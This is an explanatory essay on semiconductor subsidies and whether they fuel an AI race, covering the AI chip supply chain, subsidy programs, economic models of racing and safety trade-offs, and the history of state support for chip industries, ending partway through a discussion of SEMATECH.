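# Semiconductor Subsidies and the AI Race

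## Chip subsidies, AI chips and what is meant by an AI race

A chip subsidy is public money that lowers the cost of making semiconductor chips. It can be a grant, a tax credit, a low-interest loan, a loan guarantee or a government purchase of shares. The United States, China, the European Union, Japan and South Korea all run large subsidy programs, mainly to help companies build fabs, the factories that make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers.

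Chips matter to artificial intelligence (AI) because developers have improved AI models largely by using more compute, the computing power for training and running models. Researchers call this approach AI scaling. Most of that compute comes from AI accelerators, which are processors built for AI. A government that pays for fabs may therefore change how fast AI develops, and how fast a rival government believes it is developing. Whether this leads to an AI race depends on several steps between building a fab and AI developers' decisions, and any of those steps can fail.

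### Making an AI accelerator

American companies do most AI chip design. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) names Nvidia as the leading company, followed by AMD and Broadcom, which helps large data-center operators such as Google design their own chips. None of the three owns a leading-edge fab, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For accelerators, that foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

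TSMC then makes the processor itself, a type of chip called leading-edge logic. Engineers rank manufacturing processes by "node", a label in nanometers, with smaller numbers meaning denser circuits. Data center accelerators are made at the 3 to 5 nanometer nodes, according to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that fabs need to reach those nodes. These machines print circuit patterns with light of very short wavelength. The OECD's capacity figures cover a broader class, everything below 20 nanometers. In September 2025 Taiwan could process 1.55 million wafers of that class a month, the United States 0.84 million and China 0.39 million.

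A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make HBM in large quantities.

The last step is advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. In TSMC's version, the processor and the HBM stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Older methods cannot fit in enough connections, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. TSMC's Arizona fab produces Nvidia's Blackwell processors in volume, but all of them still cross the Pacific for packaging, and nobody makes HBM in the United States, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America* reported.

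Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated the market is at each step, using an index that sums the squares of market shares. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and US antitrust agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Lithography for leading-edge logic scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174, while the use of frontier AI models scores about 1,150. Nearly all of the few sellers are in one bloc, a group of countries that share chip supply and restrict a rival group. The United States and its allies hold every step described above. China has the world's largest capacity in older logic chips, but it depended on foreign HBM until December 2024, when new US export controls (rules that require a license to sell abroad) effectively ended that trade.

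### Forms of subsidy and who bears the risk

The forms of subsidy for a chip factory differ mainly in who loses money if the factory fails and who gains if it succeeds.

With a grant, the government pays part of the cost and gets nothing back whether the project succeeds or fails. *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes how the US Commerce Department pays its grants in installments, each after the company proves that it has reached a milestone such as installing equipment or producing a minimum number of chips. This shifts some of the risk to the company, because one that stalls early has spent mostly its own money. For 27 of its first 40 projects, Commerce also negotiated a share of any unusually high profits for taxpayers.

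A tax credit works by formula, so officials don't choose the recipients or set terms for each one. At 35 percent, the current US rate, the company in this example could claim $3.5 billion once the plant is in service, even if its chips sell poorly. *Implementing Industrial Policy*, in American Affairs, contrasts this with grants, which give officials more control because the money goes to particular manufacturers under explicit conditions and is easy to follow. A tax holiday leaves still more of the risk with the company, because a fab that never makes a profit gets nothing from it. China exempts producers of chips at 28 nanometers and below from income tax for up to ten years, but only once they turn a profit, according to Institut Montaigne, a French think tank.

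Loans are a worse deal for the public than they seem, because the government can lose the whole sum but can earn only interest. A loan guarantee, under which a bank lends and the government pays if the borrower cannot, carries much the same risk but requires no public money up front. In *Evaluating a new tool*, written for the policy group Employ America, Datta argues that warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, can correct this imbalance. The US government attached warrants to its 1980 rescue of the carmaker Chrysler and made about $300 million on them.

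When a government buys shares outright, it gains and loses with the other owners, but it owns part of the whole company rather than just the fab it wanted. In August 2025 the US government converted Intel's chip awards into a 9.9 percent stake, worth $8.9 billion at the time. Datta points out that most of Intel's value lies in its profitable business of designing processors, while the foundry business that justified the awards lost more than $13 billion in 2024. If the two businesses' interests diverge, the government's interest as a shareholder may conflict with its reason for funding Intel.

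The OECD found that industrial companies in Japan, South Korea and the United States receive subsidies mainly as tax concessions, while European companies receive more grants. Chinese companies also receive grants, along with very large amounts of credit from state banks at below-market rates. The OECD's database does not yet count share purchases. This is a serious gap for chips because China's state investment funds subsidize industry by buying stakes in companies, as the journal American Affairs describes.

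### The main programs and their stated aims

The US CHIPS and Science Act, signed on August 9, 2022, committed $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for manufacturers (*A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains*, 2026). It also created a 25 percent investment tax credit for projects that begin construction by the end of 2026, and Congress raised the rate to 35 percent in 2025. China created its National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, often called the Big Fund, in 2014. It added a second fund in 2019 and a third, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), in 2024. The EU Chips Act took effect in September 2023 with a target of 43 billion euros in public and private investment. Japan announced in November 2024 that it would put at least 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) into chips and AI by fiscal year 2030. South Korea raised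 its tax credits for chip investment in 2023 and announced a package of 26 trillion won (about $19 billion), much of it in loans, in May 2024. These totals are hard to compare because some include loans or expected private money and others do not.

*A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that most of the 17 countries active in chip production supported the industry between 2010 and 2022, and that the average jurisdiction spent about $12.8 billion. Taiwan is an exception. Its companies dominate leading-edge logic chips, but the researchers found no industrial subsidies there in that period, though Taiwan may have offered them earlier.

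Governments give several reasons for subsidizing chip-making. The oldest in the American debate is security of supply. The US share of world chip-making capacity fell from around 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), and pandemic shortages exposed the country's dependence on foreign chips. Some members of Congress wanted domestic chips for weapons, and others worried about competition with China. Jobs were another concern, and applicants for US grants must make commitments to workers and local communities. In a legislative proposal, the European Commission (2026) cites similar motives for the EU Chips Act: structural dependence on foreign suppliers, weak competitiveness and declining industrial capacity. Japan treats chips as critical goods under a 2022 law on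 economic security, and China's planners have long sought self-sufficiency.

AI leadership has recently become a higher priority in American chip policy. *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) cites $874 million in awards proposed in the summer of 2026 for memory, optical links, chip stacking and other parts of AI computing. The total is small compared with the original grants, but it marks a change in what officials count as success.

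The aims of chip subsidies can conflict, and a project can serve one without serving the others. The Commerce Department awarded Bosch $225 million for a California plant that makes silicon-carbide chips for power electronics. That may help secure supply for American manufacturers, but it does nothing for AI accelerators. An Arizona fab that ships its processors to Taiwan for packaging adds to the supply of AI chips but leaves much of the dependence on Taiwan in place. TSMC wanted to bring workers from Taiwan to finish its Arizona plant sooner, and local construction unions objected because they wanted the jobs. Whether a program worked therefore depends on which aim is being judged, and a program that fails as a jobs policy could still speed up AI.

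### Racing: speed and reduced precaution

Racing means that AI developers or states speed up, or cut precautions, because they fear that a rival will get ahead. The definition depends on motive, so a company that trains a larger model because chips became cheaper is scaling rather than racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give a stricter definition of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. An actor races if its decisions about advanced AI are driven primarily by the goal of getting there faster than others. They add that racing involves a willingness to give up some safety for competitive advantage. Experts often combine speed and reduced safety in one definition. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, defines "competitive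 dynamics" as rapid development for advantage that raises the risk of releasing unsafe systems.

Chip subsidies can increase a developer's speed without changing its precautions. A developer can double its compute and keep every safety test, or skip tests to release a model a month earlier without using any extra chips. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical model of an AI race, developers who follow safety procedures use extra resources to do so and advance at speed 1, while those who ignore the procedures avoid that burden and advance at some speed greater than 1. Skipping precautions is thus one way to gain speed, and extra chips are another. In principle, a developer with plenty of chips has less need to skip precautions, but its gain may put pressure on rivals who are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who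 fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, which suggests that the gap between rivals could matter more than the total supply of chips.

Those who favor racing usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum score it as follows. If neither side races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the opponent does, racing scores higher, so both race and both end up worse off than if they had held back. The two philosophers reject this model, arguing that winning may not bring the dominance that makes the prize worth 4, that a race raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, and that each side can influence whether the other races. The last point seems to me the most important, because a subsidy is one way a state might push its rival toward racing or away from it.

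Rivalry between states is harder to restrain than rivalry between companies. Regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within one country, but no regulator has authority over both the United States and China, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes.

### The chain from subsidy to racing

For a chip subsidy to cause racing through the chips it pays for, four links must hold.

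1. Subsidy to capacity. Companies must build plants that they would not have built without the money, a property that economists call additionality. The link breaks if the company had already decided to build, or if the project dies anyway. Intel cancelled a 30 billion euro fab in Magdeburg, Germany, despite the offer of public support.
2. Capacity to AI chips. The new plants must add to the supply of accelerators. Many cannot. A fab designed for power or analog chips cannot switch to logic or memory, the OECD found. Even a leading-edge logic fab adds few accelerators while HBM or packaging is the scarcer part, as Epoch AI judged to be the case in 2024 and 2025.
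3. AI chips to larger training runs. Developers must use the extra accelerators to train bigger models. They may instead use them to serve existing customers, or lack the electricity to run them. Export controls can also keep the chips away from one side entirely.
4. Larger runs to racing. Rivals must respond out of fear by speeding up, cutting precautions or both. The link breaks if they ignore the larger runs, or if everyone is scaling for ordinary commercial reasons and keeps its safety practices.

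The losses at each link multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the subsidized capacity is additional, a quarter of that goes into accelerators, and a third of those accelerators train new models. Then only about 4 percent of the subsidized capacity ends up in additional training. The fourth link can't be reduced to a percentage, because a rival could be alarmed by a small change in compute or not react to a large one.

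Two complications make the chain harder to test. A government may react to the announcement of a subsidy years before the fab makes anything, in which case the chips play no part in spreading fear. A state that already believes it is in a race also has a reason to subsidize fabs, so the belief may lead to the subsidy. Large subsidies and hurried AI development in the same country are therefore weak evidence that the subsidies sped up AI development.

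## What economic models predict about subsidies and races

Researchers can use economic models to change a subsidy while holding everything else constant, which they can't do with history. Trade models cover the first link of the chain, from subsidy to capacity, and help explain why governments pay for fabs. Contest and race models cover the fourth link, from larger training runs to racing. The numbers in these models are assumptions or illustrations, so the predicted direction of an effect is more reliable than its predicted size.

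### Why one government gains and two may lose

A subsidy to exporters usually costs a country more than it earns, because foreign buyers get much of the money through lower prices. In *Export subsidies and international market share rivalry* (1985), the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed an exception. Where a few companies share a world market and earn unusually high profits, a government can use a subsidy to shift some of that profit from a foreign company to a domestic one. The subsidy convinces the foreign company that the domestic company will produce a lot, so the foreign company cuts its output.

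Suppose two companies in different countries make the same chip and sell all of it to buyers elsewhere. The first chip would sell for $30 more than it cost to make, and every million chips sold lowers the price by $1. Without subsidies, each company makes 10 million chips and earns $100 million. If one government pays its company $7.50 per chip, that company expands to 15 million chips and the other shrinks to 7.5 million. The subsidized company earns $225 million, half of it from taxpayers, so its country ends up $12.5 million better off. The other company's profit falls to about $56 million.

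If both governments subsidize, each does best by paying $6 per chip. Both companies then make 12 million chips, the price falls, and each country earns only $72 million after paying for the subsidy. If one country stopped alone, it would earn $64 million. In *International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, Spencer and Brander (1983) had also found that each producing country has a reason to subsidize research, though the producing countries together would be better off if none did.

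In the example, buyers gain $88 million, more than the $56 million the two producing countries lose between them. AI developers are among the buyers in the real chip market, so a subsidy contest that is a waste of money for the governments can still give developers more and cheaper chips.

The best policy depends on whether companies choose quantities, as in the example, or prices. When they choose prices, the best policy is generally a tax, as Eaton and Grossman showed in *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly* (1986). A tax pushes up the home company's price, which lets the foreign company raise its own price too, and both earn more. Leading-edge foundries probably resemble the quantity case, since their main decision is how much capacity to build years ahead. The case for subsidizing older chips is weaker if their makers have spare capacity and compete on price.

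### When both countries can gain

A product has network effects when each buyer benefits from other people using it too. Buyers ignore the benefit their purchases bring to others, so they buy too little, and a subsidy can correct the shortfall. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (Hashimzade and Sun, 2026) adds network effects to a trade model with one company in each of two countries. Each government subsidizes its own company's research. All the buyers live in one country, whose government can also tax the foreign company's sales.

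The result depends on how strong the network effects are and how easily one company's product can replace the other's. When the products were moderately good substitutes, the importing country gained from the policy contest and the exporting country lost, no matter how strong the network effects were. When the products were almost unrelated, both countries gained once the network effects were strong enough. The range in which both gained was widest for complements, which are products that buyers use together.

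Hashimzade and Sun give chips as one of their examples, and their mathematics also covers goods that one industry sells to another. For those goods, network effects come from shared technical standards and from specialized services that grow up around a widely used product. American and Chinese accelerators do much the same job, so they are substitutes. HBM and leading-edge logic are complements because an accelerator needs both, so a South Korean subsidy for memory and an American subsidy for logic could benefit both countries. The finding seems to fit subsidies within a bloc better than subsidies in rival blocs. It also leaves out any danger from AI, so "better off" means only that buyers, companies and taxpayers gain more than they lose.

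The two models disagree about how a rival's subsidy changes a government's best response. In the Brander and Spencer example, a government's best subsidy falls from $7.50 to $6 when its rival's subsidy rises from zero to $6. Hashimzade and Sun find that one country's subsidy raises the other's best subsidy, though the effect can be small. With their cost figures, moderate substitutes and fairly strong network effects, a rise in the importing country's subsidy from zero to 40 percent of research costs raises the exporter's best subsidy from 4.5 to 6.1 percent. Neither model gives governments a commercial reason to match a rival dollar for dollar, so any that do probably have other motives.

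### A contest between two blocs

Trade models treat chips as goods to sell. A contest model treats them as a means of winning something, such as leadership in AI. Suppose two blocs buy x1 and x2 units of compute at unit costs c1 and c2, and compete for a prize worth V. Each bloc's chance of winning equals its share of the total compute. Bloc 1's expected payoff is then:

V·x1/(x1 + x2) − c1·x1

One more unit of compute raises bloc 1's expected winnings by V·x2/(x1 + x2)². Bloc 1 keeps buying until this gain equals c1, and bloc 2 keeps buying until V·x1/(x1 + x2)² equals c2. Dividing one condition by the other gives x1/x2 = c2/c1, so the bloc with cheaper compute buys proportionally more. Adding the two conditions gives total compute of V/(c1 + c2). Together, these results give x1 = V·c2/(c1 + c2)² and x2 = V·c1/(c1 + c2)².

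The table sets V at 100 and the unsubsidized cost at 1. A subsidy cuts the cost to 0.8, and taxpayers cover the difference.

| Case | Bloc 1's compute | Bloc 2's compute | Total | Odds | Public bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidies | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 to 50 | 0 |
| Bloc 1 subsidizes | 30.9 | 24.7 | 55.6 | 56 to 44 | 6.2 |
| Both subsidize | 31.25 | 31.25 | 62.5 | 50 to 50 | 12.5 |

When both blocs subsidize, total compute rises by 25 percent and each bloc's odds of winning return to their original level. Developers in each bloc still spend 25 of their own money, so the public pays for the whole increase. This is an arms race in the ordinary sense, since each side spends more without improving its odds.

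The one-sided subsidy is also a net loss for Bloc 1, whose developers gain 5.9 while its taxpayers pay 6.2. Bloc 2 hardly reduces its compute, whereas in the chip example the rival company cut its output by a quarter. The subsidy makes sense only if the government values victory more than the developers do, though the difference need not be large. When developers value victory at 100, a government gains by introducing the subsidy if it values victory at more than about 106, and a rival government gains by matching the subsidy if it values victory at more than about 118.

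States may well value victory more than companies do, because they worry about being dominated by a rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a coefficient for how intense the rivalry is. A country that pauses for safety while its rival continues therefore becomes less secure by definition. In the model, both countries cut safety work to the lowest level possible. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that relative capability matters more than safety.

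### Which assumptions drive the contest result

The matched subsidies look wasteful because the prize is fixed. If the benefits of AI instead grow with total compute, some of the extra 12.5 units are worth their cost.

The contest also makes each side's chance of winning exactly proportional to its compute. Economists often relax this by raising each side's compute to a power r before comparing the two. A higher r makes extra compute matter more, so the unsubsidized blocs buy 25 units between them if r is 0.5 and 75 if r is 1.5. In both cases, cutting both sides' costs by 20 percent still raises total compute by 25 percent and leaves the odds even.

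For chip subsidies, the weakest assumption is that the money lowers the price of compute one for one, because a chip subsidy lowers only the cost of making chips. If manufacturing made up a tenth of the cost of compute, a 20 percent subsidy in both blocs would cut the cost of compute by 2 percent and raise total compute from 50 to 51.

Sellers may also capture subsidies meant for their customers. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, studied a subsidy for companies that build applications on another developer's AI model. Under some conditions, the developer responds by raising its fee by more than the subsidy and sharing less technical information, so the subsidized companies pay more than before. The few companies that sell leading-edge foundry services or accelerators may have similar power to capture subsidies.

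Some governments subsidize the use of compute directly. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) cites Beijing's city government, which committed 100 million yuan a year to computing subsidies for companies that provide AI model services. In the paper's model, subsidies for adapting AI models to particular tasks help consumers only when compute and data preparation are already fairly cheap. Chip subsidies that make compute cheaper could therefore make these adaptation subsidies more effective. But adapting an existing model takes far less compute than training a new one, so adaptation subsidies need not lead to larger training runs.

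### How a lead affects precaution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that includes safety, which the contest leaves out, and much later work starts from it. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds the AI. The probability that the AI succeeds equals the winner's safety level. If it fails, it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

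A success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. Enmity is 0 if a team does not mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level, s, depends only on its lead over the next team, Δ, and on enmity, e. To overtake the leader, the follower must cut its own safety below s − Δ, so winning would be worth less than s − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), so overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore sets s to Δ/e, or chooses total safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

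The formula can be used to calculate how a subsidy changes the risk of disaster. Suppose enmity is 1, the leader's capability is 1.0 and the follower's is 0.7. The leader's safety level is then 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. A subsidy that adds 0.2 to the follower's capability narrows the lead to 0.1 and raises the risk to 90 percent. The same subsidy to the leader lowers it to 50 percent. If both receive it, the lead stays at 0.3 and the risk at 70 percent. A much larger subsidy to the follower, adding 0.8, would put it ahead by 0.5 and also lower the risk to 50 percent.

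In this model, a subsidy is most dangerous when it makes rivals equal. If American developers lead, Chinese subsidies that close the gap would reduce precaution, and American subsidies that widen it would increase precaution. Matched subsidies would cancel out. Less enmity helps in every case. For example, at an enmity of e = 0.5, the original lead of 0.3 supports a safety level of 0.6.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds it. A disaster ends both firms' profits, so even a selfish leader has a reason to stop. In the pattern they call pacing, the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then pauses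 until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up, while the follower races the whole time.

Both firms race when the hazard is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh's model does not include subsidies, but a subsidy that helps the follower catch up sooner would presumably shorten the leader's pause. In the middle range, just announcing a subsidy might move both firms from pacing to racing.

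*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the gap between two states in much the same way, with a frontrunner that may pause from a position of strength and a laggard tempted to cut corners. Experimental support for the idea is modest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants chose between safe and unsafe development round by round. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Being ahead made players safer when both had played safe in the previous round, but this effect was statistically significant only after accounting for each player's opening choice. Both patterns came from exploratory analysis, after the planned hypotheses about risk levels and attitudes to risk had failed.

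### When cheaper compute reduces safety

In these race models, capability comes free. In the model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, developers must buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. This makes theirs the closest model to a chip subsidy. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, as in the contest between the blocs. Performance p and safety s follow two formulas, in which Xp and Xs are the compute spent on each:

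p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how fast safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. The chance that a developer avoids causing a disaster is s/(1 + s).

For identical developers, cheaper compute reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β and improves it if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is θ = 1, and a developer doubles its compute for both safety and performance. If θ is 1.5, s falls by 16 percent, because the system becomes harder to control faster than safety work improves. If θ is 0.5, s rises by 19 percent. Matched subsidies can therefore change the level of risk in this model, whereas they do not in *Racing to the Precipice*. The crucial unknown is θ. Jensen and colleagues think a strong trade-off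 between safety and performance is probably more likely, though they also cite research in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew.

Unless θ is low, a modest discount on one developer's compute makes the outcome less safe, for the same reason that a discount for everyone does. As that developer's compute becomes nearly free, however, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100 percent, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can use its cheap compute for safety. This result depends on the prize being fixed. If a developer also values better AI for its own sake, it may keep spending on performance after its rivals have dropped out.

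The rule that a wider gap between developers leaves room for precaution also holds only under some conditions. Jensen and colleagues compared subsidies for a more productive developer with subsidies for its weaker rival. When safety reduced performance a lot, subsidizing the stronger developer was better, because a bigger lead took pressure off it. When safety reduced performance only a little and any developer could cause a disaster, subsidizing the stronger one was worse, because the weaker one cut corners to keep up. Where the trade-off between safety and performance was steepest, giving no subsidy was safer than any of the moderate subsidies they compared. If only the winner can cause a disaster, as Armstrong and colleagues assume, the weaker developer's shortcuts matter much less and widening the gap is usually safer.

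Subsidizing the more careful developer reduces the risk of disaster if that developer believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals do and only the winner can cause a disaster. If its views are only somewhat more cautious, subsidizing it can increase the risk, because its rivals respond by cutting corners. When developers differ instead in how much they fear disaster, it is often safer to subsidize the less fearful one, because it reacts more strongly to competitive pressure. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer at many parameter values but did not prove them.

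### More competitors and less time

A subsidy can also bring a new competitor into the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Three laboratories under a common rule would accept a month's delay if it lowered cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, by 0.25 percentage points. Racing separately, each would require a reduction of 8.3 points, mostly because a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning, and partly because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates.

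More laboratories make this worse. In Gan's main case, two racing laboratories put 11 percent of their compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three laboratories the figures are 50 and 75 percent, and with four they are 95 and 81 percent. These figures are illustrative, because Gan fitted the model to the 75 percent risk in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In another version, Gan fixed the danger that each laboratory adds. Each laboratory may then do less research as rivals join, but the total risk still rose in every case he calculated.

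*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed and raises the risk. Giving each firm more resources, as a broad subsidy does, always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also raises the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A government that spreads its money over many developers might therefore create more danger than one that spends the same amount on a few.

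Faster progress also leaves less time for safety research, even if no developer cuts its safety budget. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI improves twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to use the systems at each level of capability before better ones replace them. Gan assumes a similar effect in his model, where a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger of every later system by almost two-thirds.

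Extra chips speed up research less than proportionally. Gan assumes that a laboratory must quadruple its research compute to double its pace, so the 25 percent increase in compute from matched subsidies in the contest would speed up research by only about 12 percent. Paying for more safety work also has a weak effect unless someone limits speed. When Gan made every laboratory spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to about 54 percent, but the laboratories used part of the added safety to go faster, raising research from 50 to 75 percent of compute.

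### If the prize is shared

All these results depend on developers gaining an advantage by arriving early. Writers in Lawfare argue that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer each other's work, and that AI products have few of the network effects that keep an early leader on top. If they are right, many developers can succeed, and a developer that gets ahead mostly helps its rivals.

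In Gan's model, making the prize half as sensitive to a head start reduces research from 50 to 8 percent of compute and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. If speed brings no advantage in winning the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls to 12 percent. It would fall to 6 percent, the same as under a common rule, if every laboratory immediately published all its findings about capabilities, because none could then get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish more slowly and less completely, and publication also helps foreign rivals.

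A rival can copy a training method, but it has to build or buy accelerators, and export controls can keep it from buying them. Knowledge spillovers may therefore weaken the race for ideas while leaving a reason to race for compute.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that an advantage for the first company to release an AI system can lead to premature release, especially when companies use similar technology. But competition can also slow companies down, because a company may wait to learn from its rivals' mistakes. In that case, a subsidy that lowers the cost of entering would bring in companies that had been waiting, which could be good or bad depending on how much everyone learns from them.

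### If rivals cannot see each other

Precaution depends on the size of the lead only if rivals know how large it is. Armstrong and colleagues also modeled races in which they do not. If no team knows any capabilities, even its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, μ/(en), where μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. The actual gap does not affect that choice, and neither does a subsidy that nobody can assess. If each team knows only its own capability, its safety rises with that capability, so a secret subsidy makes its recipient more careful whether it is ahead or behind. Races in the model were always safest when no team knew any capabilities.

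Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for a time, because a firm that breaks the pause can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is nearly the opposite of the conclusion about secrecy in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close only adds pressure. When firms can respond to each other, they can also use this knowledge to punish cheating, which gives them a reason to hold back.

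Subsidies complicate both accounts because governments usually announce them, whereas developers can keep a training run secret. A state that cannot see its rival's AI models can still see its rival's fab budget, and it may infer more from that budget than the chips justify. None of these economic models includes this mistake. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has another common limitation. Its two players are identical and their safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, so it cannot show how a rival would react to a subsidy that only one side receives.

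## Historical cases and estimates of learning in chip production

Economic models usually assume that a chip subsidy adds capacity or lowers costs. The industry's history can test this assumption, which is the first step in how a subsidy could affect the AI race. It can also help show who else gains from a subsidy, because chipmakers learn from one another as well as from their own experience. If a subsidy in one country also cuts costs in a rival country, it changes the gap between them less than the size of the subsidy suggests.

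### How governments started chip industries

In the United States, the military was the main early customer for integrated circuits. It bought 72 percent of those produced in 1965 and required its contractors to share technology, according to *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026).

In the 1950s Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry decided which companies could license foreign chip technology, and in 40 percent of cases it forced changes to the agreement that favored the Japanese company. By the 1970s the government was sponsoring joint research by companies on very large scale integration, meaning chips with more than 100,000 components. The state telephone company, NTT, shared its designs and production methods for new memory chips with other companies at little cost. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers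 in the Semiconductor Industry*, cite the political scientist Daniel Okimoto's view that Japanese companies could not have caught up so fast without NTT's help. Japan won a large share of the memory market but largely missed the graphics processors that AI later depended on, according to the Bush Center's *The Do’s and Don’ts of industrial policy*.

South Korea named semiconductors as a strategic product in its plan for 1977 to 1981, when its income per person was about the same as Guatemala's. It protected the home market and set up a research institute to work with the conglomerates Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. The government paid for most semiconductor research through the 1980s. The three companies formed 22 technology alliances with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985, and each bought companies in the United States. Japanese firms shared much less with them because they expected the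 Koreans to become competitors. By 1992 Samsung had sold five of the seven generations of memory chips that Irwin and Klenow studied.

Taiwan had mostly small and medium-sized companies, so its government did more of the work itself. In the mid-1970s it set up a public research center with a pilot plant, which developed its technology with the American company RCA. The center passed that technology to private companies through licenses and spin-offs, including TSMC, founded in 1987. *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the government recruited Morris Chang, a former head of the chip business at Texas Instruments, to start TSMC. TSMC made chips only for other companies, so a chip designer no longer needed its own fab. Nvidia still relies on that arrangement, and the Taiwanese program may have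 done more for AI than any of the others, though nobody planned it for that purpose.

China has supported chip-making since the 1960s with many of the same tools but less success. Goldberg and colleagues write that it has yet to reach the frontier in any part of the supply chain. They favor political scientist John Minnich's explanation that, until the 2010s, most chips used in China went into goods for export, so the government could not offer foreign companies a large home market in exchange for their technology.

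Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. The claim rests on a handful of cases. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were all American allies whose governments spent heavily on the industry, so it is hard to separate the effect of foreign technology from the effect of the money. The claim is also about how industries start, and China has already absorbed a good deal of foreign technology and now has a far larger home market, so its past doesn't settle how far it can go alone.

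None of these cases proves additionality, because nobody can observe what companies such as Samsung would have done without public research money. The evidence for it is strongest in Taiwan, where the government built the pilot plant and took on all the early research risk.

### SEMATECH

By the mid-1980s American companies were losing market share to Japan, and the US government tried joint research too. In 1987 it helped 14 chip companies set up SEMATECH, a consortium that worked on production methods and equipment. The Defense Department contributed up to $100 million a year, just under half the budget. Members paid 1 percent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and lent SEMATECH more than half of its technical staff.

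Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked whether joining the Sematech consortium led companies to do more research. Sematech might have raised its members' research spending by committing them to work that benefits the whole industry and that no company would pay for alone, which would have justified a subsidy. Or it might have lowered their spending by letting them share work that each had been doing separately, and companies have good reason to pay for such savings themselves.

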